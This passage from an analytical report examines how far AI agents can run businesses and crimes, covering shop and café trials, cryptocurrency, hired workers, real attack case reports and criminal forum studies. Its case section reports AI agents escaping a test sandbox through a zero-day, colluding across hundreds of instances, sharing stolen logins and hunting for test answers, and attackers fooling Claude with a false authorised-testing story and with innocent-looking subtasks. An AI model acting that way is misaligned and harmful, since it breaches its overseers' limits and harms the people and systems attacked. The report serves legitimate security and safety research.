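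Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, which helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that both used the same model and so had the same blind spots, which suggests a gang could not keep a gullible agent from being tricked just by having a copy supervise it.

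Claudius remained easy to fool. It and its AI manager were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. When staff were naming the manager, another employee claimed without evidence that part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius believed this, then confused naming the manager with electing one and announced that a human employee was now chief executive. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists try the machine, they got it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Sellers of stolen passwords would have more practice at deception and a stronger motive than these people, who were playing.

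Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of these failures. If so, a criminal could reduce this weakness by retraining an open-weight model to bargain harder. Vending-Bench 2 shows that newer models can already haggle with dishonest suppliers, but those suppliers are also language models and use a fairly narrow range of tricks.

### A shop, a café and fifteen start-ups

In 2026 Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of whole premises. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave $100,000 and a company card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired staff. Slashdot quotes an SFGate reporter who visited in September, about five months after the experiment became public, and found no other customers. The balance had fallen to $60,000, and sales fell far short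 of the cost of running the model.

Mona, the agent in charge of a café in Stockholm, also arranged electricity and internet contracts and obtained permits for serving food and outdoor seating, according to Financial Radars. It knew less about kitchens. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Within weeks of opening in April, the café had taken more than $5,700, but less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-off costs, so these early figures don't show whether the café could eventually pay for itself.

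The newest trial used the strongest public models. As Faisal (2026) describes in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Andon Labs had three models start five online businesses each, beginning on 30 November 2026. Every business got $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments and web hosting. Humans were not allowed to help. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the results for each business, which give these totals:

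| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least, and an agent that did nothing would have beaten it. The same model took over AISI's hardened network in all twelve attempts. The contrast suggests uneven ability, but the comparison isn't fair, because AISI's network had a way in and nobody knows whether the fifteen business ideas had any customers. Few human founders would make a profit in their first 77 hours, either.

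The rules also excluded much of what makes crime profitable. Agents could not make unsolicited contact with strangers, the first step in phishing, scam calls and extortion. They also had to give refunds easily, and fraudsters do not give refunds. The trial therefore tested whether agents can attract willing customers, which many criminals do not need to do.

### Servers, accounts and identity checks

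In all of these trials, a real company backed the agent. Andon Labs signed the shop's lease, formally employs its staff and gave the fifteen start-ups their bank accounts. An agent working for itself would have to get a lease, staff and bank accounts without a legal identity.

AISI tested part of this in 2025 with RepliBench, a set of tasks that measure whether a model could copy itself to new computers and keep running there, including by obtaining money and servers. The models could rent servers from cloud providers but struggled to pass the identity checks that many financial services require. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, but were improving quickly.

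Those results are old, and newer models would surely do better at the parts that need only technical skill. Andon Labs' trials don't show how much better newer models are at passing identity checks, because the company supplied the accounts. Mona's permits show that an agent can now deal with a bureaucracy on behalf of a business that legally exists. Without such a business, an agent needs a real person's identity to pass a check, and it can't get one just by being more intelligent. It would have to steal an identity or find somebody willing to lend theirs, as North Korean remote workers have done.

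Servers are easier to replace. Guan and colleagues' worm could usually install its own language model on a suitable captured machine. An agent that can do this needs no cloud account or payment card, though it loses each machine when the owner notices. A gang already has accounts and can give them to its agent, as Andon Labs did with its own agent.

### What cryptocurrency changes for an agent

Creating a cryptocurrency wallet requires no identity check. Software can do it as easily as a person can, by generating a pair of cryptographic keys. Marino and Juels (2026) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that this makes cryptocurrency more dangerous for an AI agent to control than ordinary money. A bank can freeze an account or halt a payment when it discovers that the customer is a rogue program. No single institution can do this on a blockchain, the shared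 public ledger that records a cryptocurrency's transactions, and the addresses do not reveal who or what controls them.

Marino and Juels also discuss smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and release it automatically when a condition is met. A buyer and a seller who don't trust each other can use one instead of having a forum administrator hold the payment, which could give a newcomer with no reputation a way to trade. But the program can act only on information it receives in digital form. It can check that a file matches a known fingerprint, for example, but not whether a stolen password will still work tomorrow or whether a launderer has handed over the cash.

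The controls apply again when somebody wants to exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Marino and Juels accept that authorities can sometimes intervene at the exchanges, although some exchanges enforce identity checks poorly. A human thief eventually wants to buy things such as a flat or a car, but an AI agent that wanted only more computing power could spend cryptocurrency directly with any provider that accepted it. Marino and Juels describe a payment standard, x402, that already lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money. An agent that spent its cryptocurrency directly might avoid much of the cash-out stage, but one that worked for a human gang would not, because its owners would still want money they could spend.

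Irreversible payments also put the agent at risk. If Claudius had paid for its tungsten cubes in Bitcoin and the seller had sent nothing, no bank could have returned the money, and the seller's Bitcoin address would not have revealed who had taken it. A credit card, whose charges can be disputed, would be safer for an agent as trusting as Claudius.

Marino and Juels's best-known example of an agent with money is Terminal of Truths, which had a wallet containing an obscure token called GOAT. It promoted the token online, and the value of its holding rose above $1 million. This shows that an agent can attract money by attracting attention, but the agent may not have been able to sell its tokens for that sum, since selling a large holding of an obscure token usually drives down the price.

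### Hiring people who don't know what they are part of

An AI agent can hire people for tasks that require a physical body or identity documents. Online platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork let clients hire strangers for small jobs, and RentAHuman offers people's services to AI agents. Some people worry that an agent could divide a crime into tasks that each look innocent and hire a different person for each one. The workers would usually commit no offence, because the law generally does not punish people who don't know that their task is part of a crime, and they would have little to tell the police.

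Criminals already recruit money mules with invented jobs, without using AI. An agent could write the advertisements and conduct the interviews at almost no cost. Fortune (2026) reports that the lead agent in Andon Labs' businesses posted job listings, read applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers without human help.

Andon Labs' shop is a better guide to how well an agent manages the people it hires than a platform's list of people for hire, which doesn't record completed jobs. One of Luna's workers was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and people at the company then reviewed the decision and carried it out. Another worker told IEEE Spectrum,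 as quoted by Slashdot, "It's almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended.

That worker's good sense helped the shop, but it would endanger a crime. Workers need to understand what their employer is trying to do in order to correct its mistakes, so those kept unaware of a crime could not help in this way. Workers may also talk about what they see. Mona's baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", where any customer could see them.

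Dividing the work more finely makes each task look more innocent but requires more people. Suppose that each worker independently has a 5% chance of becoming suspicious and telling somebody. With ten workers, the chance that nobody does is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

If the agent splits the same work among thirty people and this halves the risk from each, the chance falls to 0.975^30, or about 47%. Splitting the work helps only if the risk per worker falls faster than the number of workers grows. These numbers are invented. Distant workers who never meet may also be less likely than café staff to discuss the work with each other.

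The people Luna and Mona hired also knew that a real company employed them and guaranteed their pay. An agent with no company behind it would probably attract fewer applicants, or more desperate ones. It might more easily hire people who suspect the truth and don't care, but they would be accomplices, who could cheat it or inform on it.

### Why so few businesses run themselves

Luna's shop has lost money, and so did all fifteen start-ups. If AI agents could run profitable operations unaided, lawful AI-run businesses would probably be common already. They should appear before criminal ones, because a lawful business can use banks and courts and does not have to hide.

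Competition explains part of this. Anyone can rent the same model, so if an agent can design greeting cards, thousands of other people can have one do the same, and the price falls until hardly anybody makes a profit. So an agent's business can be unprofitable even if the agent does its work well. Criminals face less price competition, because most people with access to a good model don't want to commit crimes, and a ransomware victim can't go to another gang for a lower price. But gangs compete for victims who can pay, and if many of them used the same agents, victims would learn to recognise the methods.

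The cost of running the model is a weaker explanation than it was. Luna's sales did not cover that cost, but running GPT-6 Sol for a simulated year on Vending-Bench 2 cost less than 1% of its final balance. The two differ mainly in sales. In the simulation, a formula makes customers buy from a well-stocked machine, whereas real people walked past Luna's shop.

The pace of progress is a better reason for caution. The record on Vending-Bench 2 has risen by about $820 a month, and Grok's score rose from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7. Companies take time to set up, so even if agents became good enough this autumn, their businesses might not be visible until next year. The fifteen start-ups are only weak evidence that the strongest models aren't already good enough. They lost an average of $183 each. If one such business in fifty earned $9,000, it would cover the losses of the other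 49, and at that success rate there would be about a 74% chance that all fifteen failed (0.98^15). Somebody who could start thousands of businesses cheaply might still make a profit, as might a fraudster with thousands of targets.

The scarcity of AI-run businesses is therefore some evidence that agents can't yet run a whole operation by themselves, lawful or not. It is much weaker evidence about what agents could do for a gang that keeps people in charge. Project Vend's second phase mostly made money, with humans approving purchases, stocking shelves and rescuing Claudius from bad deals. Even after the first phase lost money, Anthropic thought that AI middle managers could plausibly arrive soon, and warned that people could use them to finance harmful activities.

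## Case reports: what AI did and what people still did in real attacks

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic caught a criminal who had used its AI agent Claude Code, which writes programs and runs commands, for much of the work of an extortion business. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published that August, describes how the criminal used the agent to break into organisations, steal their data and demand money for keeping it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

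### A ransom based on the victim's own accounts

The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that listed preferred methods and target priorities and falsely described the work as authorised security testing. Claude Code then scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords and helped extend intrusions in progress. When antivirus software detected its tools, Claude Code wrote new versions.

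Claude Code also did work that a gang would normally leave to its most experienced members. It decided which data to copy and studied stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000 in Bitcoin. The ransom notes mentioned the victim's finances and number of employees, and included threats based on the regulations in the victim's industry. It also drew up plans that compared ways of making money from the same data, such as extorting the organisation, selling the data or blackmailing individuals named in it. Anthropic gives a simulated example of a plan for an organisation that depends on donors, which includes a threat to expose the largest donors.

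This is an early real case of the tailored extortion that Zhuo and colleagues expect. Conti had to buy company databases to judge what a victim could afford, whereas Claude Code could read the victim's own accounts. Those accounts show how much money an organisation has, but not how much its managers would pay to keep patients' records private.

Anthropic does not report whether anybody paid, and the number of victims does not settle the question. If each of the 17 had an independent 5% chance of paying, the chance that nobody paid would be

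0.95^17 ≈ 42%

It would be only 0.4% if victims paid at the same rate as ransomware victims in 2025, which was 28%. The 28% rate may be too high for this campaign, because many ransomware victims also need a key to get their files back. The criminal could have made anywhere from nothing to millions of dollars.

It is also unclear how closely the criminal supervised the work. In August, Anthropic stressed that Claude Code had made both tactical and strategic decisions. Three months later, when comparing this campaign with a more automated one, Anthropic stressed that people were still directing the operations.

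### Espionage with people at the approval points

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the more automated campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that was after secrets rather than money. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

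The group had built software that divided an attack into small technical tasks and gave them to many copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few points to approve the move from exploring a system to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw and exploring the system behind it, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes.

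If people's shortest times go with the AI's shortest times, and the longest with the longest, people did about 3–5% of the work in these examples. Anthropic puts people's share of the whole campaign at 10–20%, so they probably spent much of their effort on other parts of it, perhaps on starting each operation.

The 80–90% figure describes only activity during the intrusions, because Anthropic inferred it from the number, speed and pattern of the requests that Claude received. It leaves out building the software, deciding whose secrets were worth stealing and using them afterwards. An intrusion may take thousands of requests, but it is worthless if the single decision about whom to target was wrong.

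If the figure did measure the share of labour saved, though, the same people could run five to ten times as many intrusions, by the formula used earlier. But Claude often overstated what it had found. It reported finding passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

Checking the AI's findings can use up much of the time it saves. In a hypothetical intrusion, AI cuts the human work from 10 hours to 1.5, so output per person rises almost sevenfold. If the AI also reports three false discoveries that each take an hour to rule out, the person works 4.5 hours, and output only slightly more than doubles.

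Anthropic regarded these false claims as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Newer models succeed far more reliably on practice networks, but a spy also has to know whether a document is secret, current and useful, and can't confirm that using the computers on the victim's network.

The attackers relied overwhelmingly on publicly available security tools, which fits Saxe's argument that most attackers are not held back by a lack of new exploits. They also did not need to bargain or launder money. Anthropic found signs that the attackers passed their access to other teams after getting the information they wanted.

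### Wages earned under false names

North Korea makes money by placing workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Anthropic cites FBI assessments that the scheme brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the country's weapons programmes.

Anthropic found many Claude accounts that belonged to such workers. They used Claude to invent careers, tailor applications and get help during interviews and coding tests. Once hired, they used it to write code and deal with colleagues. About 61% of their activity was work on the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% was general programming and scripting, 10% was interview preparation and 3% was programming for servers. Anthropic's simulated examples of their questions include how to use Outlook and what a smiley face means.

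North Korea used to train these workers for years at elite universities, which probably limited how many it could deploy. Anthropic believes AI has removed this limit, because people who cannot code or write professional English can now hold engineering jobs.

The evidence that the workers use Claude heavily is stronger than the evidence that they depend on it completely. Anthropic can see what they ask Claude but not what they could do without it, and workers who don't need help have no reason to ask. The evidence that they hold jobs at Fortune 500 companies comes from public reporting, not Anthropic's data.

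This fraud suits AI unusually well. Andon Labs' agents struggled to find customers, but here the employer has already advertised for a programmer, and the AI-written software is apparently good enough that the employer keeps paying. The deception is about who does the work. The fraudster also collects wages every month without having to threaten anyone or demand a ransom.

But a company normally sends a new employee a laptop, checks an identity document and pays wages into a bank account. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping the workers with these steps. She kept the companies' laptops at her home and connected them so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The workers used stolen American identities, and she received wages in her own bank accounts and sent money abroad. The US Justice Department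 said the scheme involved more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million.

AI may let each worker hold several jobs at once, as Anthropic expects. Each extra job still needs an identity, an account and usually another laptop kept by a helper. If the number of helpers doesn't grow, it will soon limit how many jobs the workers can hold.

The same report describes a ransomware seller in Britain who apparently could not write working encryption without Claude, yet advertised packages on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. The seller still had to win buyers' trust. Anthropic describes the malware as capable but doesn't say how many packages were sold.

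### The ransomware agent that lost the key

In the summer of 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig reported an attack by an operator it called JadePuffer. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) described the attack as the first documented extortion operation that a language model had run from start to finish.

The agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It searched the machine for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, then attacked a separate database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, deleted the originals, left a ransom note, and then deleted whole databases. It ran more than 600 separate pieces of code during the attack. When a login to an account it had created failed, it worked out the likely cause and issued a correct replacement 31 seconds later.

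Clark argues that neither a person nor a fixed program would have behaved like this. A person could hardly have diagnosed the fault and written the new code so quickly. The code was also full of comments explaining each step, which people seldom add to commands they will use only once. This is good evidence that a model did most of the technical work.

The evidence does not fully support the description "end to end". Clark also told CyberScoop, in *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, that a person had chosen the victim, set up the operation and supplied the servers. The agent logged in to the database with an administrator's password that it had not found on the victim's systems. CyberScoop takes this as a sign that a person had obtained the password in an earlier break-in, but Clark's original report does not establish where it came from.

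The agent botched the extortion. It generated an encryption key and displayed it once, but never saved it or sent it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. According to a comment in the code, the agent had backed up the data before deleting it, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

It is unclear who would have received a ransom. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from programming documentation, so the model may have remembered it, much as Claudius made up a payment account for its shop. But the address is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years, and someone has always moved the money out immediately. Clark could not tell whether that person was the operator or a stranger who collects payments sent there by mistake.

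The entry point may also have been a poor choice. Clark mentions text planted on the system for an attacker to read, which suggests that Sysdig had set up the Langflow machine as a decoy. If so, we can learn little from its weaknesses about how the agent would have done against a machine that somebody was trying to protect.

The operator came back later in July with a purpose-built ransomware program, according to Sysdig's *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026). The program looked for about 180 types of file, including those that hold trained AI models. It locked the encryption key in a way the operator could undo, which corrected the most damaging mistake of the first attack. During the intrusion, the agent tried a series of scripts and in less than five and a half minutes reached one that could move the program from a restricted part of the machine to the rest of it. The agent sent the scripts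 in forms that simple automated security checks would be unlikely to recognise.

Clark does not establish whether AI or a person wrote the new ransomware. The victim still had to email somebody for payment instructions, and Sysdig found no website for leaked data and no sign that the attacker had stolen any. The operation had improved technically within weeks, but its operational security apparently had not. The operator returned to the same Langflow machine with the same email address, which let Sysdig link the two attacks.

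In a more conventional ransomware attack, a person handled the ransom negotiations. Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the attack in *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*. Several agents worked on different layers of a large company's network defences, and Unit 42 thought the same work would have taken human teams about two weeks. The attacker told Unit 42 during the negotiations that the agents ran on leading AI models. But the attacker had a reason to exaggerate, since a victim who fears AI agents that never tire may pay sooner.

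### Seven hundred agents looking for test answers

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network over a weekend. The company could not say in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) which model was responsible or who was running it. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

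OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require exploiting software flaws. To measure the agents' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that its customers' models have, and it had confined the agents to an environment without open internet access. OpenAI found that the agents had looked for a way to cheat. They escaped by exploiting a zero-day in a service that supplied their software packages. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their tasks, and tried to get the solutions from there.

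An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it. Of the cases here, this comes closest to an attack by AI alone, because nobody directed the individual steps and the agents chose the victim themselves. But OpenAI had given them the goal of solving the tasks and paid for the computers they ran on.

InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations whose staff spent six days at OpenAI. The inquiry found that roughly 700 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, managed to communicate and achieved things that none could have done alone.

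The agents began leaving notes in May, during training, when one that needed a missing file left a request for it in the shared package service. Other agents later found notes like this and added their own. By July, according to OpenAI, they had conventions for sorting messages, addressing one another, sharing tools and settling conflicts between their plans. When one agent found the login details of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, it posted them for the rest. Agents working on separate tasks could pick up where another had stopped.

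Human criminals usually charge one another for this kind of help, but OpenAI's agents shared stolen passwords for free. A gang that ran its own agents could avoid some of the sales, deposits and quarrels of a criminal market, although it would still have to deal with outsiders such as money launderers. The agents readily used notes from unknown sources, which could be a weakness because a defender might leave false ones. Knostic's *Lessons learned from the Hugging Face security team* records a suggestion that deceiving the agents would have helped the defence.

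The agents were also persistent. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions they took between 9 and 13 July. The temporary environments where they ran code kept disappearing, and each new one started empty, but Hugging Face found that the agents rebuilt their tools and carried on. Once they could run code on one of the company's machines, they gained administrative control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

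Difficult tasks seem to have driven much of this. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join in. A person who could not solve a task might have given up or told the testers that it was impossible. An agent that keeps trying is valuable to a criminal, unless it attacks someone the criminal did not plan to target.

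Most of the 17,600 actions failed. Hugging Face found that these failures helped hide the intrusion, because its staff had to pick out the few actions that mattered from thousands that led nowhere, across several systems, while the agents kept trying new routes. The company's detection software, which uses a language model to sort warnings, eventually found the intrusion. According to Knostic, alerts had gone off, but at the wrong level of urgency. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

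OpenAI missed more obvious warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool led staff to agents that were using the package service to communicate and to reach other systems, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the service until it stopped working. OpenAI repaired it, restricted what agents could do with it and resumed testing on 7 July, the day before the next escape began. In both companies, the agents set off alarms well before anyone stopped them. AISI's hardened range had nobody to respond to alerts, but these events suggest that having people on duty does not help much if they misjudge the alerts.

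The agents hid their identity less well than their activity. Hugging Face captured some of their logs from an outside machine that the agents had taken over, and it found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI connected the agents to the break-in on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face passwords in files they had stored and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords after the break-in. Similar traces could have led police to a gang's servers, although a gang would not have called its victim to compare findings. OpenAI also found that the models sometimes tried to mislead the automated systems that scored their work, but it found little sign that they tried to mislead people.

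The agents got some of their equipment without paying for it. They used login details that strangers had left exposed on the internet, and they took over a program that a cloud company's customer had left open, which gave them a base outside OpenAI. An agent without a bank account could partly avoid renting servers this way, but these methods would not have supplied the much larger computers that ran the models.

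Nobody tried to make money from the break-in. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to hold material related to the tests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira, who noticed that whenever the agents sent the cloud system a destructive command, they asked it only to simulate the result. Even so, Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under American computer-crime law.

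The case is limited evidence about crime because the agents had no profit motive. A test solution was useful to them as soon as they had a copy. An extortionist who had reached the same machines would still have had to find something that Hugging Face would pay to protect, make a believable threat, settle on a price and collect the money.

### The same stages in five cases

The table breaks each case down by the eight competences introduced at the beginning. "Unknown" means no investigator has published evidence about that competence, and a dash means the attackers did not need it.

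| Competence | Extortion, 2025 | Espionage, 2025 | North Korean workers | JadePuffer, 2026 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target selection | person set priorities, AI searched | person | person, with AI's help | person | AI |
| Initial access | AI and person | AI, with approval | AI-written applications, human applicant | AI | AI |
| Movement through the network | AI, under direction | AI, with approval | – | AI, with a password from elsewhere | AI |
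| Evasion | AI rewrote tools | unknown | AI hid gaps in skill and language | AI disguised its scripts in the second attack | AI, noisily |
| Operational security | provider found the accounts | provider found the accounts | helpers supplied cover, provider found accounts | operator reused an email address | agents left traces |
| Logistics | person | person | people | person | OpenAI's computers, strangers' accounts |
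| Negotiation | AI set demands, talks unknown | – | – | AI wrote a note, talks unknown | – |
| Cash-out | unknown | – | people, through wages | unknown | – |

AI did much of the work listed in the rows about networks, and by 2026 it needed little help with it. The bottom two rows are nearly empty. None of the five cases includes evidence that an AI agent bargained with a victim or turned the proceeds into spendable money. Money certainly reached the offenders in only one case, where they received it as wages through human helpers.

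An empty row means that claims about AI carrying out whole crimes rest on cases in which nobody has seen the end. The row does not show that AI cannot do the work. Claude Code's demands suggest that it could at least prepare for a negotiation, and a criminal might have used another model or account to conduct one.

The table also doesn't show how quickly attackers can fix errors. JadePuffer's operator fixed the lost-key problem within weeks. Other criminals can learn from Sysdig's report instead of making the same mistake themselves, and one instruction to the agent would correct a wrong Bitcoin address. Chapman's part in the North Korean scheme is harder to replace, because somebody has to live at the address where the laptops arrive.

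### What each investigator could see

Which stages of an attack a report covers depends largely on who wrote it. Anthropic can read what an offender asks Claude to do, so it can describe ransom notes in detail, but it cannot see the offender's Bitcoin wallet or the victim's reply. It also cannot see any work the offender did with a rival's model. Sysdig saw the code that arrived on the victim's machine but not the instructions behind it, so it could not tell whether the operator or the model had chosen the Bitcoin address. Hugging Face, as a victim, could not tell whether its attacker was using a company's model or an open-weight one.

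The break-in at Hugging Face is so well documented because OpenAI, which owned the attacking models, had strong reasons to publish what it found. It could search its own records and read the reasoning the models wrote down as they worked. Criminal gangs are unlikely to publish the equivalent, so the fullest account of an AI attack comes from one that was not a crime for profit.

Companies also have an interest in how these attacks are reported. Sysdig and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against attacks like the ones they describe, so a frightening attack on a customer or a decoy is good publicity, especially if it is "the first" of its kind. The technical findings may be accurate, but a headline can overstate them, as JadePuffer's did. AI companies have mixed motives, because a report of misuse is embarrassing but also advertises how capable the model is and how well the company monitors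 its customers. OpenAI had a reason to emphasise that its commercial safeguards would have caught the behaviour. It tested this after the event, but it called those tests preliminary, and they are weaker evidence than an outsider's would be.

These reports over-represent careless offenders, as records of human crime do, so they probably make criminals who use AI seem clumsier than they are. The extortionist and the spies both sent their plans to a company that could read them and close their accounts. Somebody running an open-weight model on private equipment would avoid this and would not appear in any AI company's report. Sysdig recognised that JadePuffer used a model partly from the explanations in the code, so an attacker who removed them would look more like a person.

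These case reports may also make the AI seem more successful than it is, because they mostly leave out attacks that fail early. Some failures become public. Google reported in May 2026 that criminals had used AI to make a zero-day exploit that contained errors, and an attempt on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, failed. But nobody knows how many attempts fail unnoticed for each one that becomes a case report, so these cases can show that an attack is possible but not how often it works.

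## Forums, surveys and crime statistics: how far criminals have adopted AI

Researchers need evidence about many offenders to find out how common AI is in cybercrime. Some of it comes from public forums where criminals trade advice and services. Hughes and colleagues, at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, studied what people wrote about AI on these forums in the three years after ChatGPT appeared.

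### What forum members said up to the end of 2025

The researchers searched CrimeBB, a database of more than 100 million posts spanning over 15 years, for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding". Vibe coding means describing a program to a model and using the code it writes without checking it closely. The search found 808,526 discussion threads, and the researchers kept the 97,895 that began between 1 November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

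There were too many threads to read them all closely, so the researchers selected 3,203: 300 at random, 300 spread across topics that software had identified, and 2,603 that an open-weight model had flagged as being about vibe coding or hacking with AI. Two of the researchers read these and noted recurring themes without fixing a list beforehand. One also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

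About four fifths of the model's picks were relevant, but they were unusually long and detailed, and they left out some of the most common uses of AI. Hughes and colleagues write that this sample would have been "wholly misleading" by itself, so the random threads were essential. Anyone who searches a forum for AI hacking will find examples, and may wrongly conclude that they are typical.

AI helped novices little. Many asked for free access to "dark AI" products such as WormGPT, which sellers advertised as chatbots without safeguards, but hardly anyone described achieving anything with them. People who said they had developed one such product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Novices who wanted to commit a crime did better with ready-made scripts, which were plentiful and already worked.

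People who could already program found AI more useful, mostly for fixing errors and writing routine code, and often for lawful jobs or hobbies. They warned that users had to know enough to catch the model's mistakes. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new flaw or meaningfully improve malware. When one member explained how to disguise malware using a Chinese model, another replied that such methods would make a security analyst's job much easier.

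Safeguards seem to have helped. From late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks, ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, had become hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to models they could run on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because the model never changes. But these models were slower and much less capable, and they needed powerful equipment. Fake nude pictures of real people also sold for about a dollar each, which suggests that most customers could not easily get a mainstream model to make them.

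Newcomers to the forums valued company and a shared identity, which a chatbot could not give them, as much as technical knowledge, and many resented AI-written posts. "I come here for human interaction," one wrote. Hughes and colleagues therefore think that people have exaggerated chatbots' role as hacking instructors.

AI had spread furthest in schemes that earn very little per attempt, such as filling websites with text to collect advertising money, selling hastily made e-books and running fake romantic chats. People still did a lot of the work in these schemes by hand. Some romance scammers complained that lonely men now talked to chatbots instead of them, and a few concluded that offering a real woman had become a selling point.

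The researchers found almost no discussion of using agents to set up servers, run a criminal service or cash out. They take this as evidence that few people were using agents for these tasks, since somebody normally sells a tool or writes a guide when a method is useful. But people may also discuss a method less once it works and they have fewer questions. The researchers suggest this is why discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined. Discussion of agents never had such a peak, which supports their view that few people were using them. Still, a gang with a profitable method has good reason not to mention it on a forum that anyone can join.

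### Ability without skill

The security researcher Bruce Schneier gave a much more worrying account in July 2026, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*. He argues that for most of history, people had to acquire a skill before they could do something difficult. Computers changed this by letting "script kiddies" use hacking tools that experts had written, without understanding them. In his view, AI widens this gap between skill and ability, because a model can break into a network, steal data and deploy ransomware with little direction.

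Schneier's main concern is the moral code that people learn along with a skill. Doctors know how to poison someone and engineers know where to put explosives on a bridge, but very few of them use that knowledge to do harm. Schneier attributes this to the code they learn during their long training. Someone who gets the same ability from a model has had neither the training nor the code that comes with it.

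Long training also filters out people who would do harm. One reader of the essay replied that a would-be murderer has to hide dangerous impulses from teachers for years to qualify as a doctor, and that most such people look for an easier route. AI removes that filter too, so Schneier's conclusion holds under either explanation.

The forum study challenges the argument in two ways. First, by the end of 2025, most novices had not gained the ability Schneier describes. Second, skilled people in cybercrime were never as harmless as doctors, because years of learning on a criminal forum teach a person to admire technical mastery but not to obey the law.

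Forums, though, also let newcomers meet access brokers and launderers and build a reputation with them. Somebody who learns only from a model misses this, which is a serious handicap for extortion but not for a person who only wants to wreck a hospital's computers. Schneier's argument is therefore stronger for sabotage than for crime that has to make a profit.

### The surge of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, less than a year after the forum sample ended, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access to commercial models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice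 would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

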